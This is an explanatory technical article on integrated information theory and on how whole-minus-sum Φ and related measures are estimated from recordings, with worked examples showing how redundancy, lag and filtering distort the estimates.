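# Estimating integrated information from data, and how redundancy distorts the estimates

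## What is integrated information?

Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is a measure of how much information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. The concept comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Neuroscientists have since built simpler statistical measures on the same idea and computed them from brain recordings, and researchers in other fields have applied them to many kinds of complex systems.

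### The theory and its versions

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) started from two properties of experience. An experience is informative, because having it rules out a vast number of others. It is also unified, in that nobody can see the left half of the visual field independently of the right half. Tononi illustrated each property with a device that lacks it. A photodiode that beeps when a screen lights up distinguishes only two states, or 1 bit of information, whereas a person looking at the same screen could have been seeing any frame of any film. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera, with a million binary photodiodes, can take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 joint states, but the photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would perform as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces. By contrast, on Tononi's account, cutting the fibres between the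 two halves of a human brain leaves two separate subjects of experience. He concluded that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, which Φ measures.

To find Φ in this first version, we divide the system in two, replace the outputs of one half with random noise, and measure how varied the other half's responses are. We then swap the halves, repeat the measurement, and add the two results. Φ is this sum for the division across which the halves affect each other least, after adjusting for their size.

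In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) extended the theory to systems that change state in discrete time steps, so Φ depends on the state a system has just entered. They stated the central claim as an identity: "consciousness is integrated information". In the third version, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) derived the mathematics from axioms about experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) released the current version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, as a preprint, and it was published in a journal in 2023. Its axioms are that experience exists and that every experience is intrinsic, specific, unitary, definite and structured. Lower-case φ now measures how far a set of units resists division, and a set is conscious if its φ exceeds that of every set overlapping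 it. Capital Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the components in that set's internal structure, and represents the quantity of consciousness.

The formalism has thus become much more elaborate than its core comparison between a whole and its parts. Standard information theory can express that comparison, and the measures that people compute from recordings are based on it.

### Entropy, mutual information and the sum of the parts

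Entropy is uncertainty about an outcome before it is known. If an outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A loaded die has less than a fair one because some faces are more likely than others. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

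Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Two coins tossed separately have a mutual information of 0. A coin and a photograph of how it landed have 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, so it is the same whether one guesses the coin from the photograph or the photograph from the coin, and by itself it does not show that either one causes the other.

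The two things compared can also be one system at two moments. Write X(t) for the state of a system at time t and τ for the lag, the time step between the two states. The time-delayed mutual information is then

I(X(t); X(t+τ)).

If a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, its current state provides 1 bit of information about its state one step later, provided an observer is equally likely to start watching when it is on or off. If a new coin toss sets the lamp at every step, its current state provides no information about the next. In real systems, integrated information (Φ) depends on the lag chosen. Tononi remarked that stimulating half of a brain would change nothing in the other half within a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ at that scale would be zero. He expected Φ to peak somewhere between tens and hundreds of milliseconds.

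A partition assigns every unit of the system X to exactly one part, so two parts M1 and M2 satisfy M1 ∪ M2 = X and M1 ∩ M2 = ∅. Balduzzi and Tononi showed why the choice of partition matters with a system of four units arranged in two pairs. The units in each pair copy each other's last output, and the pairs do not interact. The whole system generates 4 bits of information. If the partition separates the two pairs, each part accounts for 2 bits and none are left over, which is the right answer for two separate systems. If it splits both pairs instead, the parts account for 0 bits and all 4 appear integrated. Φ is therefore always measured across the minimum information partition, the one across which the parts are least integrated.

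Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, combined these pieces into the measure that researchers now call whole-minus-sum Φ:

Φ = I(X(t); X(t+τ)) − I(M1(t); M1(t+τ)) − I(M2(t); M2(t+τ)).

The first term is the information that the state of the whole gives about its own state a lag later. The other two are the information that each part's state gives about that part's later state. This measure is the simplest of several candidates, six of which Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared in *Measuring Integrated Information*.

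### Three systems of two units

The formula is easy to work by hand for two units that each hold one bit. They can be partitioned in only one way, so no search is needed. The lag is one step. In the first two systems, two fair coins set the starting bits, so the joint states 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely. In the third system, a single coin sets both bits.

| What the units do | Whole (bits) | First unit alone | Second unit alone | Whole minus sum |
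|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own random bit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The two swap their random bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Both hold the same random bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When each unit keeps its own bit, the next joint state is the same as the present one. Knowing the present state narrows four equally likely next states to one, so the whole carries 2 bits about what comes next. Each unit's present bit also determines its own next bit, so each unit carries 1 bit about its own next state. Subtracting the two units' total from the whole's 2 bits leaves 0, as it should for two units that don't interact.

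If the two units instead swap bits at each step, 01 becomes 10, 10 becomes 01, and 00 and 11 stay the same. Each present state still leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, so the whole again carries 2 bits. The parts carry 0 bits, because each unit's next bit is copied from the other unit and its own present bit doesn't help predict it. The difference is +2 bits, the maximum for two binary units.

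In the third system, the only possible states are 00 and 11, and the system stays in whichever one it starts in. The whole system has only 1 bit of information. Each unit predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 1 bit per unit. These are the same bit, but the formula subtracts it twice, giving 1 − 2 = −1. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes this as double-counting and calls the consequence paradoxical, because the parts seem to store more information than the whole system.

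### Redundancy and synergy

A negative amount of integration has no obvious meaning, and some researchers have treated it as a reason to discard the measure. Negative values can be explained by distinguishing two ways that sources can provide information about a target, as Williams and Beer (2010) do in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Suppose there are two sources, R1 and R2, and a target S. If both sources are copies of S, either one alone determines S, and the information is redundant. If S is the exclusive-or of the sources (1 when they differ, 0 when they match), neither source alone gives any information about S. When R1 is 1, for example, S is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on R2, but the two sources together determine S. Information that is available only from the sources together is called synergy.

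For redundancy, Williams and Beer proposed going through the outcomes of S one at a time, finding how much the less informative source reveals about each, and averaging:

Red = Σ p(s) min{ I(S=s; R1), I(S=s; R2) }.

Synergy then follows by subtraction. The information from each source is its unique share plus the redundant share. The information from both together is the two unique shares, plus the redundant share counted once, plus the synergy. Hence

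Syn = I(S; R1, R2) − I(S; R1) − I(S; R2) + Red.

Moving Red to the other side of the equation gives the whole minus the parts, which equals synergy minus redundancy. A result of zero may therefore mean that the sources have neither synergy nor redundancy, or that they have large but equal amounts of both.

Decomposing whole-minus-sum Φ takes more terms, because the parts' futures must be separated as well as their pasts, but the same problem arises. The positive terms include synergy and information that moves from one part to the other, as in the swap. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of synergy in which the first unit's next bit is the exclusive-or of both present bits, the second unit's next bit is a fresh coin toss, and Φ is +1. Information that both parts hold in the past and both still hold in the future is subtracted.

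The cancellation can be complete. For example, two units might each have three memory cells. In the first cell, the units swap random bits at every step, which adds 2 bits to the whole and nothing to the parts. In each of the other two cells, both units permanently hold the same random bit. Together, these two cells add 2 bits to the whole and 2 bits to each part. The whole then carries 4 bits and each part carries 2, so Φ is 0, as it is for two units that never interact, even though these units exchange a bit in each direction at every step.

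### Capacity and process

In these examples, the probabilities came entirely from the coins that set the starting bits, because keeping and swapping involve no chance. IIT and the measures computed from recordings assign probabilities to the starting states in different ways.

The theory treats every state of the system as equally likely beforehand. This maximum-entropy prior assumes the least about what the system will do. Balduzzi and Tononi impose it by intervention. They put the system into each possible state in turn, let it run for one step, and note which starting states could have led to the state of interest. One of their examples has three units, each of which fires only if both of the others have just fired. Of the eight possible states, only 110 leads to 001, so entering 001 cuts eight possibilities to one and generates 3 bits. Four states lead to 000, so entering 000 generates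 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues derive the equal weighting from the axiom that experience is intrinsic, since what a system is for itself should not depend on which states an observer happened to see.

A recording contains only the states that occurred. If nothing disturbs the same system after 110, it goes to 001, then to 000, and stays there. A recording that began once the system had reached 000 would contain only that state, so its entropy and every quantity in the whole-minus-sum formula would be zero. According to the theory, the system in 000 still generates its 1 bit, because the mechanism still rules out four of the eight possible previous states.

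The two answers can differ widely for the swapping pair. Tested from all four states, it scores +2. Started once from 01, it alternates between 01 and 10. In a long recording of that run, the whole carries 1 bit, and each unit's current value perfectly predicts its next value, which gives 1 bit per unit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Started from 00, the same pair never changes and scores 0. Barrett and Seth exclude systems without any randomness from their measure, because it involves no intervention that could supply the probabilities. Noise in a real system does supply them, but the system may not visit all its possible states equally often.

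Barrett and Seth describe this as the difference between capacity and process. A measure based on the maximum-entropy prior reflects, at least in part, what the system could do, while one based on the observed distribution reflects what it was doing. They chose the observed distribution because the quantity can then be computed for continuous, noisy signals, and especially easily for Gaussian ones. They also recognized that this choice changes the claim about consciousness. It fits William James's view that consciousness is a process, and fits poorly with the claim that consciousness is identical to a capacity. Two brains with the same wiring could differ in whole-minus-sum Φ merely because one was more active during the recording.

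Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, object to calling measures computed from brain recordings approximations of the theory's Φ, because Φ is not well defined for a brain and so there is no true value from which to measure an error. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates Einstein's because physicists can bound the error when they use it to plot a rocket's course. They consider the brain measures to be proxies, like gross domestic product, which is informative about a country's standard of living although no formula links the two.

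## How is integrated information estimated from a recording?

Whole-minus-sum Φ is a difference between mutual informations, which depend on how often each pair of earlier and later states occurs. For two units that hold one bit each, there are only sixteen such probabilities. Brain signals are continuous, so the joint state of many channels almost never recurs, and counting states can't give usable estimates of the probabilities. Barrett and Seth therefore worked out the case in which the signals are jointly Gaussian (normal), since a Gaussian distribution is determined by its means and covariances, which are easy to estimate. They called the measure Φ_E, with E for empirical, because its probabilities come from the states that the system actually visited.

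### From signals to covariances

The analyst first chooses the units. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, used 64 channels, each the difference between the signals from two neighbouring electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* groups neural activity by position into 100 units, as if a ten-by-ten grid of electrodes had recorded it. Both studies computed decoder-based Φ rather than Φ_E, but Φ_E requires the same choice.

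The choice of units can reverse a result. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, analysed two randomly moving particles joined by a spring. With the two positions as the units, a stiffer spring gave a higher Φ at short lags. When they replaced one position with the centre of mass of the pair, a stiffer spring gave a lower Φ. The other position can be calculated from the remaining position and the centre of mass, so the whole contains the same information in both cases and only the parts differ.

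The formulas below also require that no channel be an exact weighted sum of the others. Researchers often re-reference scalp recordings (EEG) by subtracting the average of all channels from each one. The channels then always sum to zero, so the formulas fail unless the analyst drops a channel.

The analyst then chooses the lag τ, counted in samples. The burst-cascade study used a lag of 15 milliseconds, which is 15 samples at 1,000 samples per second but falls between samples at 250 per second.

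The method also assumes that the recording is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same throughout. This assumption justifies pooling a pair of moments from the first minute with a pair from the tenth. Barrett and Seth suggest removing trends, replacing each value with its change since the previous one, or cutting the recording into short windows. But Mediano and colleagues point out that the statistics of a long segment have probably drifted, while in a short one the system may not have had time to visit all its usual states.

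With those choices made, write x(t) for the column of n channel values at sample t, after subtracting each channel's mean, and T for the number of samples. The covariance matrix C and the lagged covariance matrix L are

C = (1/T) Σ x(t) x(t)ᵀ

L = (1/(T−τ)) Σ x(t+τ) x(t)ᵀ,

where ᵀ turns a column into a row and each sum runs over all available samples. The entry of C in row i and column j is the covariance of channels i and j at the same moment. The same entry of L is the covariance of channel i with channel j as it was τ samples earlier. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues estimated their covariances in windows of two seconds and averaged them over 600 seconds. If each window is centred on its own mean, this also keeps slow drifts out of the result.

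### From covariances to Φ

The third matrix is the partial covariance, which describes the uncertainty about the later state that remains once the earlier state is known:

P = C − L C⁻¹ Lᵀ.

For a single channel, P is the variance C multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the channel and itself τ samples later. If r is 0, the earlier value doesn't help predict the later one, and P equals C. If r is close to 1, knowing the earlier value leaves almost no uncertainty about the later one.

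The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its covariance matrix only through the determinant, which grows with the volume that the cloud of states fills. In nats,

H(X(t+τ)) = ½ ln det C + (n/2) ln(2πe)

H(X(t+τ) | X(t)) = ½ ln det P + (n/2) ln(2πe).

Entropies of continuous variables are awkward, because they can be negative and they change if someone records in volts instead of microvolts. Their difference has neither problem. The constants cancel, and a change of units multiplies both determinants by the same factor. The time-delayed mutual information is therefore

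I(X(t); X(t+τ)) = ½ ln (det C / det P).

For a part M1, one keeps only the rows and columns of C and L that belong to its channels, which gives C₁ and L₁, and computes P₁ = C₁ − L₁ C₁⁻¹ L₁ᵀ. The same steps for M2 give C₂, L₂ and P₂. Subtracting the parts from the whole gives

Φ = ½ ln (det C / det P) − ½ ln (det C₁ / det P₁) − ½ ln (det C₂ / det P₂).

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, writes this as a single fraction:

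Φ = ½ ln [ (det C · det P₁ · det P₂) / (det P · det C₁ · det C₂) ].

Φ_E is the value of this expression at the minimum information partition. Barrett and Seth search for that partition only among divisions into two parts. They defined the measure using the information the present state provides about the past, but using the future instead would give the same value because mutual information is symmetric.

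### A coupled pair worked in full

Two units are again enough to see every step. Mediano and colleagues use a pair in which each unit's next value is 0.4 times its own present value, plus 0.4 times the other's, plus noise:

X₁(t+1) = 0.4 X₁(t) + 0.4 X₂(t) + ε₁(t)

X₂(t+1) = 0.4 X₁(t) + 0.4 X₂(t) + ε₂(t).

The model is X(t+1) = A X(t) + ε(t), with every entry of A equal to 0.4. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and is independent between the units and from one step to the next. Mediano and colleagues also let the two units' noise be correlated, which changes the result greatly. The process settles into stationary behaviour because the largest eigenvalue of A, 0.8, is below 1.

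No data are needed to find the covariance matrix, since it must be the same before and after an update. This condition is the discrete-time Lyapunov equation,

C = A C Aᵀ + N,

where N is the covariance matrix of the noise, in this case the identity matrix. By symmetry, both units have the same variance v, and c is the covariance between them. Every entry of A C Aᵀ is 0.4 × 0.4 times the sum of all four entries of C, or 0.32(v + c). The equation then says

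v = 0.32(v + c) + 1

c = 0.32(v + c).

Hence v = c + 1. Substituting this into the second line gives c = 0.32 / 0.36 = 8/9, so v = 17/9, and

det C = v² − c² = 25/9 ≈ 2.778.

At a lag of one step, L = A C, and each of its entries is 0.4(v + c) = 10/9. Putting this L into the formula for the partial covariance gives P = C − A C Aᵀ, which the Lyapunov equation says is N. This makes sense, because someone who knows the present state of both units can predict everything about the next state except the new noise. The determinant of N is 1, so the whole carries

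½ ln (25/9) = ln (5/3) ≈ 0.511 nats.

An observer who sees only one unit does worse. The remaining variance is

P₁ = 17/9 − (10/9)² / (17/9) = 21/17 ≈ 1.235,

and each part carries

½ ln [ (17/9) / (21/17) ] = ½ ln (289/189) ≈ 0.212 nats.

Whole-minus-sum Φ is the difference, 0.5108 − 0.4247 ≈ 0.086 nats, or about 0.12 bits. That is only a sixth of the information in the whole, even though each unit is influenced by the other as much as by itself. The coupling gives the units a correlation of 8/17, or about 0.47, so the state of either one gives a fair amount of information about the other.

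Barrett and Seth's examples give a sense of what values of Φ_E to expect. They simulated networks of eight units with the same kind of noise and connections of strength 0.25. Φ_E was 0.032 nats for a one-way chain, 0.065 for a one-way ring, and 0.128 for a ring with connections in both directions. Splitting the network in two requires cutting one connection in the chain, two in the one-way ring, and four in the two-way ring, so these values are roughly 0.032 nats per cut connection.

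An analyst can also fit A and N to the recording and obtain the covariances from the Lyapunov equation, instead of estimating L directly at every lag of interest. If the next state depends on several past states, the analyst stacks those states into a single longer column and applies the same equation. *Multivariate autoregressive models with exogenous inputs for intracerebral responses* computes integrated information from a model fitted to the human brain's responses to electrical stimulation. *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory* uses Barrett and Seth's direct method, with covariance matrices taken from electrode signals.

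### Prediction error in place of entropy

Many signals are not Gaussian, and for them the entropy formulas are wrong. Barrett and Seth's answer was a second measure, auto-regressive Φ or Φ_AR, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It starts from a linear regression of the later state on the earlier one:

X(t+τ) = a + B X(t) + E,

where a is a column of constants, B is the regression matrix and E is the prediction error. The best linear prediction has B = L C⁻¹, and the covariance matrix of its error is C − L C⁻¹ Lᵀ. That is P again, and the identity holds for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix. Running the same regression within each part gives the errors E₁ and E₂. Across a given partition,

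Φ_AR = ½ ln (det C / det cov(E)) − ½ ln (det C₁ / det cov(E₁)) − ½ ln (det C₂ / det cov(E₂)).

Since cov(E) = P, this is the earlier formula with different names for the same matrices. For Gaussian data, Φ_AR equals Φ_E because the entropy that remains once the earlier state is known depends only on det P. For other data, Φ_AR can still be computed, but the prediction error no longer determines the entropy. Φ_AR then measures how much better a linear model predicts the whole system from its complete state than it predicts the parts from their own states. This comparison can still be useful, but it isn't an amount of information in Shannon's sense.

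In *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, Toker and Sommer (2016) recommend Φ_AR for non-Gaussian recordings, partly on the grounds that it does not require empirical covariance matrices. But Barrett and Seth say that one can skip the regressions and compute Φ_AR from the covariance matrices alone. Toker and Sommer also attribute the measure's negative values to the fact that continuous variables can have negative entropy. This can't be the explanation, because two discrete units that hold the same bit score −1. They also divide the result by a normalising factor that Barrett and Seth use only to choose the partition, so values of "Φ_AR" from the two papers are not comparable.

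To test Φ_AR, Barrett and Seth reran their networks with exponentially distributed noise, which is strongly skewed. They obtained approximately the same values as with Gaussian noise and took this as support for the measure. However, the values had to match apart from sampling error, because the two kinds of noise had the same variance. In a linear network, the connections and the noise covariance determine C through the Lyapunov equation, whatever the shape of the noise, and L follows from C. The test therefore confirms that Φ_AR doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, but not that it matches the true integrated information of the non-Gaussian networks, which Barrett and Seth did not compute.

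### What the Gaussian approximation leaves out

Covariances measure only the linear part of a relationship. The exclusive-or system described earlier is purely synergistic, and its true Φ is +1 bit. But the exclusive-or and the other unit's coin toss both have zero covariance with each of the present bits. Every entry of L is therefore zero, P equals C, and both the Gaussian formula and Φ_AR return exactly 0.

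Spikes are also difficult to handle because a neuron either fires or does not, and over short intervals the usual count is zero, so the distribution of counts is far from a bell curve. Barrett and Seth note that even the pooled activity of many spiking neurons typically follows an exponential distribution.

Signals from larger volumes of tissue are closer to Gaussian, but reports differ on how close. Toker and Sommer say that both EEG and functional MRI data tend to be non-Gaussian, while *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) reports that all the data it analyses are approximately multivariate normal. How close the data are probably depends on the recording and its processing, so each dataset needs its own check. However, the standard checks are not very reliable for time series. When Toker and Sommer applied a normality test to simulated signals that were Gaussian by construction,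 it rejected normality in 26.9% of the series from networks they had cut in two, before correction for the number of tests. This may be because such tests generally treat samples as independent, and successive samples of a time series are not.

When the Gaussian approximation is poor, the estimate of Φ can be too high or too low, even if the formula underestimates every mutual information. This is because Φ is the difference between the mutual information in the whole and in the parts. The estimate is too low if the underestimation is larger for the whole, and too high if it is larger for the parts.

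One way to avoid assuming a shape for the data's distribution is to use nearest-neighbour estimators. These measure the distance from each sample to its k-th closest neighbour, where k is a small number that the analyst picks. Short distances mean that the system often visits that region, so the distances can be used to estimate probabilities. *K-th Nearest Neighbor (KNN) Entropy Estimates of Complexity and Integration* applies this method to EEG, using an older measure of integration that compares channels at a single moment. Mediano and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour methods for computing whole-minus-sum Φ on continuous data of arbitrary distribution. However, these methods need a lot of data. The past and future of 64 channels together form a space of 128 dimensions, in which even a sample's nearest neighbour is usually too far away to give much information about the local probability.

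A Gaussian copula reshapes each channel before applying the covariance formulas. The analyst ranks the channel's values and replaces each one with the value that a normal distribution has at that rank. Reversibly relabelling values does not change mutual information, so in principle the reshaping loses nothing. It also takes little computation and stops a few extreme values from dominating the covariances. However, it corrects each channel separately, so if one channel depends on another through a symmetrical U-shaped curve, their correlation is still zero after ranking. Spike counts are also difficult to rank, because most of them are tied at zero and the tied values have no natural order.

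Discretisation sorts the values into a few bins, such as high and low, and then counts states as in the examples with coins. It can detect any dependence that remains after binning, including the exclusive-or, and it suits spikes, which are already nearly binary. But the number of states doubles with every binary channel. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that mutual information computed from raw counts is biased upwards, because chance irregularities in a small sample look like structure. In their simulation with 256 possible responses, the number that eight binary neurons can produce, the bias became negligible at about 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response. If we treat the present state as the stimulus and the next state as the response, eight binary channels would need about two million transitions by that standard,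 and sixteen would need more than a hundred billion. Bias corrections greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the requirement still grows with each added channel. Finer bins increase the bias, so an analyst who compares coarse and fine binning may mistake the added bias for information.

For recordings with dozens of channels, the Gaussian formulas therefore remain the practical choice, and what they deliver is the linear part of integration.

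### Lag, sampling rate and filtering

Φ also depends on decisions that may seem minor. The size of their effect can be calculated for the coupled pair, because its covariances are known exactly at every lag and after any linear processing. The table gives all quantities in nats, with Φ calculated from unrounded values.

| What the analyst does with the pair's signals | Whole | Each part | Whole minus sum |
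|---|---|---|---|
| Compares adjacent samples | 0.511 | 0.212 | 0.086 |
| Keeps every second sample, then compares neighbours | 0.263 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| Keeps every third sample, then compares neighbours | 0.152 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
| Averages each sample with the one before | 0.974 | 0.593 | −0.211 |
| Subtracts from each sample the one before | 0.149 | 0.068 | 0.012 |

Keeping every second sample is the same as doubling the lag. This lowers Φ by 85%, although the information in the whole only halves, and at a lag of three steps Φ is slightly negative. Φ falls because the coupling acts within one step. After that, only the sum of the two signals persists, decaying by a fifth per step, while their difference is new noise at each step. Each unit carries a noisy copy of the sum, so at long lags the parts' information is mostly redundant, which lowers Φ.

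Liardi and colleagues found a related reversal: their particle pairs with stiffer springs had higher Φ at short lags but lower Φ at long ones. Two research groups recording the same systems could therefore rank them in opposite orders if they chose different lags. Liardi and colleagues conclude that Φ tracks interaction strength only if the lag is close to the system's own timescale, but they say they don't know how far this applies to other systems.

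In a real brain, nobody knows that timescale beforehand. One can compute Φ over a range of lags and look for a peak, as Barrett and Seth did with their simulated networks. In the networks whose next state depended only on the present one, Φ_E was highest at a lag of one step. In a network with separate sets of connections acting over one, two and three steps, it peaked at two. But Φ_E compares the present with only one past moment at a time, so it can miss information that only a sequence of past states carries. The recording also limits how short the lag can be. If a scanner takes one image every two seconds, no analysis of the images alone can measure Φ at 15 milliseconds.

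Smoothing has the largest effect in the table. Averaging each sample with its predecessor is about the mildest filter possible, yet it lowers Φ from 0.086 to −0.211 without any change in the system. Adjacent averages share a sample, so each channel now appears to predict its own future well, and this raises the parts' total more than the whole. Even when the averages are two steps apart and share no samples, Φ is −0.081, compared with 0.013 for the unsmoothed signals at the same lag. The averaging has removed some of each unit's private noise and raised the correlation between the units from 0.47 to 0.67. Band-pass filters also take weighted combinations of samples, usually over a much longer stretch, so they can create predictability in the same way.

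Subtracting the previous sample from each sample, one remedy for a non-stationary recording, has a milder effect but still removes most of the pair's Φ. It suppresses slow changes, which carry most of the information that passes between the units in this pair. Comparing two conditions, such as waking and sleep, therefore requires the same channels, lag, sampling rate and filters in both. Even identical processing may not be enough if the timescale of brain activity differs between the conditions, because a fixed lag then falls at a different point of the dynamics in each.

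## Why are there several measures, and do they agree?

Balduzzi and Tononi's measure, averaged over all the states a system can enter, can be written in two ways. One is the information in the whole minus the information in the parts. The other is the uncertainty that remains when an observer treats each part separately, minus the uncertainty that remains when the observer treats the system as a whole. The two forms are equal if every starting state is equally likely, because the entropies of the parts then add up to the entropy of the whole. In a recording, the parts are usually correlated, so their entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole, and the two forms give different values. Barrett and Seth therefore obtained two measures when they replaced the equal probabilities with observed ones. Other researchers found faults in both and proposed replacements.

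### Two requirements

In *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, Oizumi, Amari and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound on integrated information. It should never be negative, and it should be zero when the parts are independent or when the system's past carries no information about its future. It should never exceed the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system, since dividing a system can't destroy more information than the system has.

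Whole-minus-sum Φ never exceeds the upper limit, because it starts with the information in the whole and only subtracts from it. However, it can fall below the lower limit. For example, its value is −1 for two units that hold the same bit.

The theory's own measure from 2008 meets both requirements on average, but not for every state. *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* (Griffith, 2014) gives an example with two binary units. The first unit's next bit is 1 if either present bit is 1, and the second unit's next bit copies the first unit's present bit. If the system enters 10, its previous state must have been 01. An observer who infers each unit's past from that unit's present bit alone gives 01 a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The measure is then log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, although two binary units can hold only 2 bits.

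### Stochastic interaction

Barrett and Seth's uncertainty-based measure uses stochastic interaction, a quantity that Ay had introduced earlier. For two parts,

Φ_SI = H(M1(t+τ) | M1(t)) + H(M2(t+τ) | M2(t)) − H(X(t+τ) | X(t)).

Each of these conditional entropies is an entropy minus a mutual information. In a stationary system the entropies don't change with time, so

Φ_SI = [H(M1) − I(M1(t); M1(t+τ))] + [H(M2) − I(M2(t); M2(t+τ))] − [H(X) − I(X(t); X(t+τ))].

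The three mutual informations together make up whole-minus-sum Φ. The three entropies, H(M1) + H(M2) − H(X), make up the mutual information between the two parts at a single moment. Hence

Φ_SI = Φ + I(M1(t); M2(t)).

For Gaussian signals, the added term is ½ ln (det C₁ · det C₂ / det C). Adding it to the earlier formula for Φ cancels the covariance matrices and leaves only the partial covariances:

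Φ_SI = ½ ln (det P₁ · det P₂ / det P).

In the coupled pair of the previous section, P₁ and P₂ are both 21/17 and det P is 1, so Φ_SI is ln (21/17), or 0.211 nats. This is the sum of whole-minus-sum Φ (0.086 nats) and the information the two units share at one moment (0.125 nats).

Φ_SI can't be negative, because knowing the state of the whole never makes a prediction worse on average. For the two units that hold the same bit, the added term raises the score from −1 to 0. But the term can also raise Φ_SI above its intended upper limit, which is the information the past carries about the future. If a fresh coin toss sets both units at every step, that information is zero, yet Φ_SI is 1 bit. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues obtained the same kind of result for two unconnected units with correlated Gaussian noise.

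Rescaling the signals does not change Φ_SI for any fixed partition, although Mediano and colleagues list it as a measure that does change, on the grounds that the entropy of a continuous variable changes. Both terms of the sum above depend only on mutual informations, which rescaling does not affect. Rescaling can matter only if the analyst divides by an entropy to choose the partition.

### Decoding with the wrong model

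Oizumi, Amari and colleagues kept the information in the whole as the starting point and changed what to subtract from it. Suppose that someone has to infer a system's earlier state x from its later state x′. The best possible decoder uses the true probabilities p(x′ | x), and on average it extracts the full time-delayed mutual information. A decoder that ignores every link between the parts uses the false model

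q(x′ | x) = p(m₁′ | m₁) · p(m₂′ | m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the states of the parts. The information that this mismatched decoder extracts is I*, and decoder-based Φ is the loss:

Φ* = I(X(t); X(t+τ)) − I*.

To find I*, one maximises the following expression over a single number β:

Ĩ(β) = Σ p(x, x′) ln q(x′ | x)^β − Σ p(x′) ln [ Σ p(x) q(x′ | x)^β ].

The sums run over x and x′, except for the one in square brackets, which runs over x. With the true model and β = 1, the expression is the ordinary mutual information. The exponent β sets how strongly the decoder relies on its model, and a value below 1 flattens the probabilities. If two parts are exact copies, the false model counts the same evidence twice, and β = ½ corrects this completely. The decoder then loses no information, so Φ* is 0. I* always lies between zero and the information in the whole, so Φ* does too.

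For Gaussian signals, write C_s for the matrix that has C₁ and C₂ as blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and likewise L_s and P_s. With K = L_s C_s⁻¹ and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

Ĩ(β) = ½ ln (det Q · det C) + ½ tr(C R) + β tr(P_s⁻¹ K Lᵀ)

Q = C⁻¹ + β Kᵀ P_s⁻¹ K

R = −β Kᵀ P_s⁻¹ K − β² P_s⁻¹ K Q⁻¹ Kᵀ P_s⁻¹.

Mediano and colleagues derived this version of the Gaussian formula. They found that the formula in the original paper was wrong, although that paper's simulation results matched theirs, and they confirmed their own version by numerical integration. Anyone who programs Φ* from the original formula will therefore get wrong values. The corrected expression has only one peak in β, so a standard optimiser finds the peak easily.

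### The nearest system without links

Geometric Φ also compares the system with one that lacks links between the parts, but it looks for the closest such system instead of fixing it in advance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln (p/q), which is zero only if the distributions p and q are the same. Then

Φ_G = min over q of Σ p(x, x′) ln [ p(x, x′) / q(x, x′) ],

where q can be any joint distribution in which each part's later state depends on the earlier state of the whole only through that part's own earlier state. The parts may still be correlated at any one moment.

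The two limits follow from the geometry. Φ_G can't be negative because it is a distance, measured to the nearest system without links between its parts. The time-delayed mutual information is the distance to the nearest system whose past and future are independent. Such a system also has no links between its parts, so Φ_G can't exceed the mutual information. Stochastic interaction, Φ_SI, is the distance to the nearest system that lacks these links and whose parts also receive independent noise. The extra condition can't reduce the distance, so Φ_G never exceeds Φ_SI.

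In the Gaussian case, the analyst starts from the regression matrix B = L C⁻¹ and looks for a matrix B′, with zeros for every pair of channels in different parts, that minimises

½ ln (det P′ / det P), where P′ = P + (B − B′) C (B − B′)ᵀ.

P′ is the covariance of the prediction error when each part is predicted only from its own past. No general closed-form solution for B′ is known, so it must be found numerically, which makes Φ_G the hardest of these measures to compute.

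### Synergy and transfer

Griffith had a different complaint about whole-minus-sum Φ. It can fall when a system does more. For example, a system might have two binary units, with all four starting states equally likely. If the first unit's next bit is 1 only when both present bits are 1, and the second unit always turns off, Φ is 0.5 bits. If the second unit instead follows the same rule as the first, Φ drops to 0.189 bits. The whole carries 0.811 bits in both cases, but the duplicate adds another 0.311 bits to the amount subtracted.

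Griffith's replacement, integrated synergy or ψ, applies the earlier formula for synergy, with the parts' present states as the sources and the future of the whole as the target:

ψ = I(X(t); X(t+τ)) − [ I(M1(t); X(t+τ)) + I(M2(t); X(t+τ)) − Red ].

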